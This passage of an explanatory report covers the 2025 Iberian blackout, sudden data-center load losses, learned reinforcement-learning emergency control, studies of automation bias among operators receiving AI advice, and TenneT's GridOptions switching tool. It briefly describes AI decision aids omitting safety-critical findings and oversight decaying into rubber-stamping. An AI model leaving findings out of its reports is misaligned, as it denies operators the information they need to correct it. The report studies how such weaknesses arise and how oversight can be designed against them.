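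The problem was high voltage. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A lightly loaded transmission line supplies reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when flows fall. Grid companies can counter this by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, or by having power stations absorb more.

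Operators had been busy in the half hour before the collapse. From 12:03 to 12:08, voltage and power on the Iberian grid oscillated 0.63 times a second, which the panel traced to inverter-type equipment in southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22, large areas of the European grid swung against each other in a slower oscillation. Operators in Spain and France followed a common protocol. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) lists three measures: they switched lines back on, reduced the flow between the two countries, and put the direct-current link between them into a mode that holds its power constant.

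The measures stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage, because the lines now carried less power. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the oscillations were pulling the voltage down. At 12:32, with about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity connected, the voltage had settled below 420 kV, within the normal range for a 400-kV grid, but it then began to rise.

| Local time | Event |
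|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise; large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, losing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, losing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
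| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the grid collapses |

An operator who immediately noticed the rise had 57 seconds before the first major trip and 79 seconds before the loss of synchronism. Operators connect Spain's shunt reactors manually and could not do so in time. The later events happened too fast for operators to intervene. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the two trips near Badajoz were 0.36 seconds apart, so a SCADA display might have shown both in the same update.

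Operators also could not tell from the grid voltage on their screens how close each plant was to disconnecting. When overvoltage protection tripped the transformer near Granada, its 400-kV side was at 417.9 kV, according to Gouverneur, and so still within limits. Some generators had protection set to trip below the voltage that the rules required them to withstand, and some tripped with no time delay.

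### Why the automatic defenses did not stop it

The panel found no single cause. Many renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed was a fixed proportion of their output. If a group of plants absorbs 20 Mvar (the unit of reactive power) for every 100 MW it generates, a 500 MW drop in output reduces its absorption by 100 Mvar, and the voltage rises when it needs to fall. Each plant that then disconnects stops absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage further for the rest.

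Conventional power stations were supposed to help control the voltage, but several large units reached their required reactive output less than 75 percent of the time. Spain also allowed its 400-kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, while some generators had to stay connected only up to that voltage. The rules therefore left almost no margin between an acceptable voltage and a mass disconnection. Rooftop solar systems disconnected too, and neither the transmission nor the distribution companies could monitor or control most of them.

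Spain's grid company, Red Eléctrica (2025), blames the conventional units. It says it planned the day assuming that every generator would follow the rules, and that its reactors and capacitors worked correctly but could not replace the fast response the conventional units were required to provide. Red Eléctrica has an obvious interest in this account, though the panel's data on the power stations support part of it. The panel also criticizes the rules for not specifying how quickly conventional units had to respond. According to pv magazine, operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. They had ten minutes between the end of the second oscillation and the voltage rise, which was long enough to connect more reactors, but they lacked the information that would have shown them the need to act quickly.

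Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* describes frequency falling toward 48 Hz and customers being cut off automatically. This load shedding corrects a shortage of generation, not high voltage, and it tends to raise the voltage because it lightens the load on the lines. More inertia would not have prevented the blackout either, as Spain and Portugal still lost synchronism when it was increased in the panel's simulations.

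To address slow operator response, the panel recommends controlling shunt reactors automatically. It also wants generators to respond to voltage directly, grid companies to verify protection settings, and Spain to keep its voltage between 380 and 420 kV. Keeping voltage in that range would also help human oversight, because a wider safety margin gives operators more time. None of the recommendations requires AI. For example, an automatic reactor switch can work like a load-shedding relay, with a voltage threshold and a delay.

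### Data centers that disconnect together

Grid companies have long planned for the sudden loss of a power station, but on July 10, 2024, the eastern United States suddenly lost about 1,500 MW of demand. According to Power Magazine, a failed lightning arrester caused a permanent fault on a 230-kV line, and automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line before the line locked out. Data centers in the area responded to the disturbance by switching to their own backup power. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* warns operators and planners that such loads can drop off in large amounts even when protection clears a fault normally. The American Public Power Association's summary of the review notes that grid operators had not anticipated the loss.

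AI control did not cause this event either, although such data centers are used to train AI, among other things. A much simpler rule probably contributed. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) refers to a "3 strikes you're out" philosophy in data-center protection: the equipment tolerates brief voltage dips but switches to backup power after the third. Each attempt to reconnect a faulty line can cause another dip, so the line's reconnection logic and the data centers' protection, though each reasonable on its own, could together turn a fault on one line into the loss of 1,500 MW of load.

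NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that losing load raises both frequency and voltage. The formula above also works for a surplus, except that the frequency rises instead of falling. On a large grid rated at 500,000 MW with H = 4 s, losing 1,500 MW of load creates a surplus of 0.3 percent, and the frequency would initially rise by only 0.02 Hz per second. Voltage near the data centers can still climb quickly, and the same loss would be far more serious on a small grid.

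The events are getting larger. PJM had another loss of about 1,500 MW in Dominion's Virginia service area in February 2025, and its largest on July 22, 2026, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*. PJM's control room reduced generation and used reactive power equipment to lower the voltage. It brought the imbalance between generation and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and the standard is 30 minutes. Operators can recover from a loss of this size, but they had no say in whether the data centers disconnected.

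On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). "Computational load" covers AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centers. An earlier alert had shown that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these customers. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that NERC went further because large reductions and oscillations in load happen within seconds, leaving little or no room for a real-time response.

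The alert sets out seven "Essential Actions":

1. Collect detailed data from each computational load, including the voltages and delays at which it disconnects and reconnects, and use it in grid models.
2. Study how much of this load an area can take, and add its sudden loss to the list of failures that planners test.
3. Review the studies again when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.
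4. Test new sites before they enter service, if possible with voltage changes of 10 percent in both directions.
5. Correct protection problems so that ordinary faults do not cut off computational load.
6. Install recorders that capture how sites behave during disturbances.
7. Give operators a way to communicate with the sites and send them instructions.

Only Action 7 gives control room operators a direct role during an emergency. The other six improve the settings, models and tests that engineers review beforehand, which is sensible for an event that develops in seconds. Action 2 would also address the surprise of July 2024, because contingency analysis can warn operators only about failures on its list.

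The fifth action has a significant gap because its goal of losing no load excludes reductions that customers initiate themselves, like those in July 2024. For such reductions, NERC asks transmission owners to work with customers on better tolerance of disturbances "where possible". Companies had to acknowledge the alert and report their progress by August 3, 2026, but they can decline to take the actions without penalty from NERC. *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026) gives December 2026 as the target for presenting new standards to NERC's board.

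### Learned emergency control

Preset rules work only for the conditions their designers had in mind, as the Iberian blackout showed. *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that engineers usually design emergency schemes offline, for an assumed worst case or a few typical cases, and that these schemes work poorly as grids become more variable. The paper proposes deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from simulated emergencies which action to take.

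Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, developed this idea from 2019 to 2022 with Google, the software company V&R Energy and the utility PacifiCorp. PNNL's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023) describes the result. HADREC's inputs are voltages and frequencies across the grid, the speeds and angles of generators, and the level of load, before and after a failure. It uses them to choose a series of corrective actions.

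The learning work focused on under-voltage load shedding. After a short circuit, air-conditioner motors can stall and draw so much current that the voltage stays low for many seconds. Load shedding disconnects some of the load so that the voltage can recover. The team also programmed two other emergency measures, dynamic braking and controlled islanding, into its simulator. Dynamic braking briefly connects a large resistor to absorb energy from generators that are speeding up. Controlled islanding splits the grid into parts that can operate separately.

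During training, a simulator applies a fault to a model of the grid and the network responds. The program then scores the outcome with a reward. For under-voltage load shedding, a simple reward has the form

reward = −a × (voltage shortfall) − b × (load shed)

where a and b are weights that the engineers choose. Suppose one response sheds 100 MW and leaves a voltage shortfall of 0.5, on a scale that combines how far and how long voltages stay low. Another sheds 300 MW and leaves a shortfall of 0.1. With a = 1,000 and b = 1, the scores are −600 and −400, so training favors shedding more load. With a = 200, they are −200 and −320, and training favors shedding less. The choice of weights is therefore a decision about how many customers may lose power to protect the rest, and it deserves the same review as a relay threshold.

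One of the team's training methods, augmented random search, makes small random changes to the network's parameters and runs the simulation with each change and its opposite. It then moves the parameters toward the changes that scored better. The simulations are independent, so a supercomputer can run many at once. The team also developed a method that helps the network adapt quickly to grid conditions that differ from those it was trained on.

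The team first ran tests on a synthetic model of Texas with about 2,000 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads meet), then on a realistic model with 20,000. It also built a hybrid controller that switches between the neural network and conventional rules, depending on which appears more reliable for the current conditions. It tested this controller on the Texas model in 110 base cases, including 20 extreme faults.

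PNNL reports that the tests met the project's targets. On PacifiCorp's models and data, it found that response time improved by about 20 percent and the amount of generation tripped by 70 percent, compared with current industrial practice. These are the developers' own results, and the final report does not state how many cases the percentages are based on or how bad the worst case was, nor does it describe any use on a live grid. The results are good evidence that learned control can work on realistic models, but they provide little evidence about how often it would fail.

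The operator's role in HADREC is also unclear. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2021) describes HADREC as a decision-support tool and contrasts it with current practice, in which operators respond to alarms and some "real time" tools run 5 to 15 minutes behind events. The laboratory also says HADREC can cut the time to act from minutes to seconds. Much of that gain disappears if an operator has to approve each action, but if nobody does, HADREC is an automatic protection scheme and people have to review it in advance.

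### Checking a threshold and checking a learned policy

A technician can check a simple under-frequency relay almost completely. If it does not operate at 59.51 Hz but operates at 59.49 Hz after the set delay, it should also operate at 59.2 Hz. A learned policy, the rule a neural network has acquired for turning measurements into actions, has no single threshold to test. Even 100 inputs with ten possible values each would give 10^100 combinations, so engineers can test only a sample.

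| | Fixed threshold | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Usually one frequency or voltage | Many measurements at once |
| Main test | Artificial signals on both sides of the threshold | Simulations of many different emergencies |
| Coverage | Nearly all values of the input | A sample of possible conditions |
| When to check again | After a change to the setting or the grid | After those changes and after any retraining |
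| Typical failure | Correct operation in a situation the setting doesn't suit | An unsuitable action in conditions unlike the training |

If a policy passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. A policy that passes 110 out of 110 tests could therefore still fail about 2.7 percent of the time. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. Simulations make that many tests feasible, but the calculation holds only if the tests represent the emergencies the policy will actually meet.

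That condition is hard to meet because the simulator may contain the designers' mistakes. A model built before July 2024 would probably have left out data centers that disconnect after three voltage dips. A model of Spain's grid that assumed every generator followed the rules would have missed the early disconnections of April 2025. A policy could pass 30,000 tests on either model and still fail on the real grid. The better models and disturbance recordings that NERC has requested would therefore also make learned control easier to check.

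The same errors affect fixed thresholds. Engineers also use simulations to choose those settings, and testing one relay shows little about how thousands of them will interact. The Iberian load-shedding schemes met their requirements but did not prevent the collapse. Testing a learned policy and relays on the same simulated emergencies, including ones that neither set of designers had seen, would be fairer than comparing the policy's performance in an unfamiliar emergency with a relay's performance on a test bench. The test would measure how much load each sheds and how often the grid collapses under each.

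There is a reasonable case for learned control over today's emergency rules. PNNL points out that engineers usually set emergency actions at least a day ahead and make them conservative, so these actions may disconnect more customers than necessary. A learned policy that uses current conditions could shed less load, or shed it in a better place. A grid company that rejects learned control because nobody can fully verify it also accepts the harm that cruder rules do to customers in each emergency.

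The Iberian blackout is weaker support for learned control than it might seem. A policy trained to shed load when voltage is low could not have helped when voltage was high, however well it had learned. Automatic reactors address high voltage more directly, and their settings are much easier to check. Learned control makes most sense where the right action depends on many measurements together and a simple rule performs measurably worse. Even there, conventional equipment can cap how much load the policy can disconnect and take over if the policy fails, so engineers can limit the harm without having to trust all of the policy's outputs.

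## Experiments on operators who receive automated advice

An operator's review is harder to test before it goes into service than a relay is, because the review changes as the operator gets used to the automation. Psychologists have studied this change for decades, and much of their work goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial process control.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events on a display where little happens. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, and a current picture of the process, which operators build by controlling it themselves. The situations operators take over are also harder than average, because the automation has already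 failed to handle them. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

Suppose an operator relieves 200 overloads a year and a new tool takes over 95 percent of them. The operator is left with the ten the tool could not solve, about one every five weeks.

Nordic grid companies are automating the activation of one type of balancing reserve, which their operators have mainly done by telephone. For *Being in Control*, Svensson (2025) interviewed and surveyed operators and other control-room experts. They reported that a more volatile grid had shifted operators' work from monitoring to acting, but they expected automation to make the work more passive and failures harder to handle. The transmission operators still wanted more automation because the grid has become so complex. Svensson concludes that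 operators need recurrent training to keep their manual skills, though her findings are expectations rather than measurements of skill.

### Four ways oversight weakens

Automation bias, which the EU's AI Act mentions by name, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, for example by reducing output at a power station that has little effect on the overloaded line. In an error of omission, the operator misses something the automation did not report, such as a failed transformer that an AI left out of its alarm summary. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the screen looks wrong. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) concerns AI models that leave out safety-critical findings when given a narrow task. It predicts that a doctor using such a model would not notice the missing finding on their own, but this is an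 inference from earlier research on automation bias.

Complacency means checking automation too little because it usually works. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treat it as a problem of attention, since people busy with other tasks look less often at what the automation is handling. Looking less often can be a sensible use of time. If an AI makes one mistake in 400 recommendations and each check takes 4 minutes, an operator spends almost 27 hours checking for every mistake found. The operator may still need to check, because a single mistake could black out a city, but few people would keep it up without support.

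Operators can also lose situation awareness, which researchers commonly divide into perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. An operator who approves a switching plan without working through it may know whether each breaker is open or closed but be unable to predict which line will overload next.

An afternoon laboratory experiment can detect automation bias, complacency or poor situation awareness, but not the loss of manual skill over a year. That loss may go unnoticed until the AI is unavailable.

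### Experiments with students, crowd workers and doctors

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, these students missed it more often than students without an aid did. Some also followed the aid's instructions when accurate gauges contradicted them.

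The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a larger randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions in a data-labeling task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably. The effect of effort is a concern for control rooms, where an operator may be able to accept a recommendation with one click but have to run a new study and make phone calls to reject it.

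Experts show less automation bias on average. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers, who earn more by working quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work, and all four studies that found no bias tested experts in this way. These counts are approximate because the survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten.

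Experts are still susceptible to automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Parasuraman and Manzey also found automation bias in both novices and experts. Grid operators are likely to do better than crowd workers, but these studies are not enough to estimate their error rate.

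Accuracy alone can hide the bias. An operator who judges 80 of 100 cases correctly both before and after seeing advice may have corrected 12 mistakes and abandoned 12 correct answers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) records answers before and after advice, so researchers can count how often people give up a correct answer and how often they reject good advice. Military cadets and members of the public identify an aircraft, receive a recommendation, and then confirm or change their answer, in ten scenarios each. The recommendation comes from an AI or a human analyst, with high or low stated confidence, and is right or wrong. A control condition has no recommendation.

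### Degrees of automation

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. Low degrees of automation collect or analyze information, higher ones select an action, and the highest carry it out. Higher degrees tended to reduce workload, and they improved performance as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people with more automation performed worse and had lower situation awareness. The harm was most likely once the automation went from analyzing information to selecting an action.

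In a control room, a state estimator or alarm filter falls below that boundary, while a recommended remedial action (a change made to relieve an overload or other violation) falls above it. The recommendation stays above the boundary even if an operator must approve it, because the AI still does the slow work on Rasmussen's decision ladder. The experiments predate current AI, and most such laboratory tasks are simpler than running a grid, so the result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

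Advice can still improve performance overall. Suppose operators decide correctly 85 percent of the time without AI, 95 percent of the time when it gives them good advice, and 55 percent of the time when it gives them bad advice. If the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, their average is

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 55% = 93%

On these assumptions, the AI improves operators' average accuracy as long as it is wrong less than a quarter of the time. However, its errors may be concentrated in unfamiliar emergencies. If it is wrong in 40 percent of those, operators' accuracy in them falls to 79 percent, below the 85 percent they would reach alone, and a grid company that looks only at average accuracy would not notice.

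### Simulated control rooms

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used a task closer to real control-room work. They asked 47 chemical engineering graduate students to run a simulated formaldehyde plant through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In one scenario, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed. In another, alarms piled up while the student tried to keep a reactor from overheating.

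All the students had on-screen procedures for responding to alarms. One group also had an AI panel that identified the likely root cause, even before an alarm, and gave the exact value to set on the controller. These students were in the loop because they had to acknowledge each suggestion and enter the value themselves.

The AI group reacted sooner, recovered from alarms faster, followed the operating procedures more accurately and reported a lower workload. The consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. The comparison puts every measure on a scale from 0 to 1, so it shows which group did better on each one but not how many seconds the AI saved.

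Abbas and colleagues report inconsistent results on situation awareness. In their abstract they report an increase, but in their analysis they report lower scores for the AI group and warn about over-reliance. One of the questionnaires is hard to interpret because its printed formula subtracts the attention a person can supply from the demands of the task, and in the standard version a lower value of that difference means better awareness. On another measure, students who acknowledged the AI's suggestions more often had higher awareness. The reported group sizes, 23 and 25, do not add up to the total of 47.

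The experiment also could not measure automation bias, because Abbas and colleagues designed it so that the AI's control suggestions were optimal. A student who followed every suggestion without thinking would have done well. The results show what good advice can do, along with a possible side effect, but they provide little evidence about whether students would have noticed bad advice.

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, also found better performance and lower workload, but warned that operators' awareness may decline as they come to depend on the system. The two teams share members and tested similar technology, so their agreement is weak independent confirmation.

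Separate evidence of a benefit comes from the nuclear industry. Abbas and colleagues summarize a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and others with 32 graduate students whose backgrounds resembled those of new nuclear operators. The students had to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. With a decision-support system, they made 25 percent fewer errors, took 25 percent less time and improved their accuracy by 18 percent. A tool that finds the right procedure can greatly help a novice who would otherwise have to search through many of them under time pressure.

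### Evidence from grid operators

There is much less research with power system operators, partly because there are few deployments to study. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in the control rooms of transmission companies as "still in its infancy". The work with operators at the grid company TenneT, such as the two think-aloud sessions in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026), concerns tool design rather than error rates.

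PNNL has developed a way to measure how operators use AI advice. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) applies it to ACAT, an early-stage neural network that recommends actions to deal with problems found by contingency analysis. The pilot had one participant, so the work demonstrates the method but cannot show how often operators accept wrong advice.

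The method is useful because contingencies rarely have a single correct answer. Wenskovitch and colleagues record how long the operator takes to carry out a plan and score the plan with two penalties. The action penalty counts switching operations and changes in generation, and the system penalty adds up how far equipment remains outside its limits. An operator who clears every overload through many switching operations would have a low system penalty and a high action penalty. The operator also completes questionnaires on trust and workload and wears a heart monitor, because the time between heartbeats varies less under mental strain. If researchers used the method with deliberately wrong recommendations, they could use the penalties to measure how much each missed error harms the grid.

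*Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes how operators from four utilities trained in PNNL's simulated control room, which has 16 consoles and a 12-meter video wall (Wenskovitch et al.). During the simulations, a trainer asked the operators what had changed, what state the grid was in and what would happen next, and rated their answers from 1 to 5. The team found that situation awareness alone did not capture how the operators thought, because they moved quickly from understanding a problem to planning a response.

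The laboratory's next course will record which displays operators open after an event and compare them with an ideal sequence:

content accuracy = correct steps / (correct steps + extra steps + missing steps)

order accuracy = longest run of shared steps in the right order / all shared steps

Suppose the ideal sequence is to check the alarm list, line flows, breaker positions, voltages and then the AI's advice. An operator opens the alarm list, the AI's advice, line flows, breaker positions and a display of generation. Four steps match, the generation display is extra and the voltages are missing, so content accuracy is 4/6, or 67 percent. Three of the four shared steps are in the right order, ignoring any steps in between, so the order score is 75 percent. It is below 100 percent because the operator read the advice before looking at the measurements. A grid company could use such a score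 to find out whether operators actually check the data before they approve the AI's advice.

None of these studies measures how often experienced grid operators err when AI gives them wrong advice. When FirstEnergy's alarm system gave no alarms in 2003, the company's operators trusted it over reports from neighboring grid operators, but one case isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

### What single sessions miss

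Most experiments also end before people have adapted to the automation. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine. Only 51 (18.6 percent) addressed how behavior changes with repeated use.

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that a trial should distinguish. The immediate effect is the change in outcomes when a person receives advice for the first time. The habituation effect compares someone who has had advice all along with someone receiving it for the first time. Together, they make up the global effect, which compares always having advice with never having it:

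global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The skilling effect is the difference in unaided performance between people who have just lost the AI and people who never had it. The figures below are invented to show how the effects can differ.

| Situation | Correct decisions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Never had AI | 80% | Baseline |
| First decision with AI | 90% | Immediate: +10 points |
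| With AI after long use | 84% | Habituation: −6; global: +4 |
| Without AI after long use | 74% | Skilling: −6 |

A single session would suggest a benefit of 10 points, but the lasting benefit is only 4. It would also not reveal the risk that operators do worse than before if the AI fails.

A longer trial can produce the same error if it shows each person advice on randomly chosen cases. If people in such a trial adapted as fully as those in the table, they would score 84 percent on cases with advice and 74 percent on cases without it, and researchers would again find a benefit of 10 points. But the cases without advice would not show how people would have performed if they had never used the AI.

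People can also come to rely on advice less over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study of Kentucky judges, who adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. An AI that makes early mistakes can lose people's trust, and frequent alerts can lead them to ignore useful ones. A single-session experiment may therefore overestimate or underestimate the benefit of advice.

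Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have the AI, some never have it, some gain it at different times and others lose it at different times. They support this design with mathematical analysis and simulations. A grid company would struggle to run such a trial alone because it has few operators, so several companies would need to pool theirs. The companies would also need a safe way to remove the AI, preferably in a training simulator. The design assumes an algorithm that stays fixed and makes a single recommendation, which excludes many language-model assistants. People can become used to those too.

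### Which remedies work

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) mentions two kinds of interface designed to reduce over-reliance: explanations, and cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with a simulated AI and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer easier to verify. If an AI recommends an action to relieve an overloaded line, a useful explanation might include the expected reduction in flow, such as 40 MW, and the measurements behind that figure. The operator can compare those measurements with SCADA and simulate the action in a conventional grid model. A list of the inputs that most influenced the neural network is harder to check.

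Asking operators for their own judgment before showing them the AI's answer is a form of cognitive forcing. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several forms, including one that required a decision before the AI's answer appeared. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Grid companies that choose tools by operator satisfaction could therefore reject the safer ones.

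Working out an alternative first also takes time. In the earlier example of an overloaded line, an operator who always did this would miss the 15-minute deadline even when the AI was right. The method suits day-ahead planning and problems that contingency analysis has found in advance. In those cases, the operator also has an alternative ready if the AI's recommendation is wrong.

A confidence display is useful only if its numbers are accurate. If an AI gives 200 recommendations with 95 percent confidence, about 10 should be wrong. If 30 are wrong, the display encourages operators to trust the AI too much. Engineers can check this for routine forecasts, but emergencies are too rare to provide enough cases. A general label, such as "still undergoing testing" in the experiment with cadets, warns operators to be cautious but doesn't identify which recommendations to doubt.

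Research in process control gives some support for training operators with deliberate AI errors. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey reported an experiment in which 24 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated plant. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it, which is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's broader conclusion that training and instructions cannot fully prevent automation bias. Fallon describes a related exercise in which trainees compare cases a model classified correctly with cases it misclassified, to learn where it tends to fail.

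Abbas and colleagues suggest monitoring the operator as well. Their software used plant data and the students' actions to predict whether a student would handle a problem successfully, with 95.8 percent accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many students failed. If only one in 20 did, a program that always predicted success would be 95 percent accurate.

Better interfaces will not help much if operators have too much to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that approval turns into rubber-stamping as the number of decisions grows, and recommends individual approval only for high-stakes cases. An operator who spends 4 minutes checking each of 120 recommendations would spend 8 hours of a 12-hour shift on checks. Routine actions with little potential for harm could instead run within fixed limits without individual approval, leaving the operator time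 to check the rest properly.

### When several companies use AI

Each of these experiments concerns one person or one control room, but many companies share a grid. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, simulated what might happen as more of these companies adopt AI. RAND, a US research organization, published the study as a working paper without formal peer review.

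The "operators" in this model are power producers and load aggregators, companies that manage the electricity use of many customers. They are players in a game and do not represent control-room staff. Each player wants to lower its costs or increase its benefit from consumption, but pays a penalty if total generation and consumption do not match:

payoff = own benefit or negative cost − λ × |power mismatch|

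where λ sets the size of the penalty. At each step, the program randomly picks one player, who may change its generation or load while the others keep their previous choices. Random communication failures prevent some players from updating. A player chooses option a, with expected payoff u(a), with probability

P(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(option))

where the sum covers all the options the player can consider. A high T makes the best option more likely, but bad options always have some chance.

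Tapia and colleagues modeled four possible benefits of AI separately: considering more options, deciding more often, losing communication less often and choosing the best option more reliably. For each benefit, they tested seven different numbers of adopters and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each number, about 1,400 runs in total.

Only the first capability caused the decline. Players with AI could consider every possible option, while those without it could consider only options close to their current choice.

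| Players with AI | Result over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 producer and 1 aggregator | Total welfare rises slowly toward the best level |
| 3 of each | It rises faster and stays fairly stable |
| 6, 10 or 12 of each | It rises quickly, but more runs fall to a much lower level |
| 6 of one type only | It rises slowly |

The best level was close to zero in the model's units, and the lower level was about −4.5 million. In the team's runs of the original game, without the AI modifications, no run that reached the lower level recovered.

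More options can lead to more mistakes. Suppose T = 1, the best option has a payoff of 0, and every other option has a payoff of −3. The player makes a bad choice 9 percent of the time with two other options and 33 percent of the time with ten. In RAND's model, distant options usually have much lower payoffs, so players choose each of them less often, but those choices change generation or load by a large amount. The next player may be unable to compensate because it can change its own output or load only by a limited amount.

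In a description of the work for general readers, RAND says operators who lack AI struggle to make sense of unexpected moves by others. But the simulated players have no understanding of others' moves. They fail to correct large mistakes because their options are limited, and they may make further mistakes themselves.

When Tapia and colleagues restricted AI players to nearby options as well, the runs settled at about −970,000, well above the lower level of −4.5 million but below the roughly −15,000 reached with one or three AI players of each type. Limits on AI therefore prevented the worst outcomes but reduced efficiency. The team raises the possibility that somewhat wider limits would do better, but did not test it.

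The results are weak evidence of how a real grid would behave. The team could not fully reproduce the game on which it based the model, and the simulations include no overloaded lines or cascading failures. No person reviews the AI's choices in the simulations either, so the paper's recommendation of human oversight, though reasonable, is untested.

The simulations do illustrate a problem that review inside one control room can miss. Suppose a line on the border between two grids is overloaded by 100 MW. The AI in each control room recommends moving 100 MW to a parallel line that has room for 150 MW. Both operators correctly check their recommendation against the same measurements, find that it solves the problem and approve it. Together they move 200 MW and overload the parallel line by 50 MW, even though neither has automation bias. To catch the mistake, the control rooms need to share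 pending actions and run contingency analysis on all of them together before anyone approves one.

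## TenneT's GridOptions, which proposes actions for operators to choose

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has a control-room tool called GridOptions that proposes ways to prevent overloads and leaves the choice to the operator. It is one of the first AI-based decision aids that a transmission company has put into operation. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which TenneT developed with the software company Artelys and Delft University of Technology. Most of the published evidence comes from people who work on the tool.

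### How switching relieves an overload

A grid is congested when the flow on a line or transformer approaches or exceeds its limit. Congestion across the Netherlands has led to refused connections, postponed maintenance and higher spending on redispatch, in which the grid company pays producers to change their output. TenneT first applied GridOptions to a part of its 110-kV grid where land is relatively cheap and developers have asked to connect many solar parks.

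Operators usually judge congestion by the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after any single element fails. An N-1 loading of 110 percent means a line would be overloaded after the worst such failure, even if it is within its limit now.

Switching can sometimes relieve the overload without redispatch. In a substation, lines and generators connect to busbars, which are heavy conductors. A switch called a busbar coupler joins two busbars. Opening it splits one connection point into two, which changes the routes the power can take.

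Suppose two solar parks feed 80 MW and 70 MW into the same substation. Two lines, each limited to 90 MW, carry this power to the same town. Line 2 has twice the reactance (opposition to alternating current) of line 1, so it carries half as much power when the coupler is closed. Opening the coupler leaves the first park on line 1 and the second on line 2.

| Illustrative case | Line 1 | Line 2 | Reduction in solar output |
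|---|---|---|---|
| Coupler closed | 100 MW | 50 MW | 0 MW |
| Coupler closed, with redispatch | 90 MW | 45 MW | 15 MW |
| Coupler open | 80 MW | 70 MW | 0 MW |

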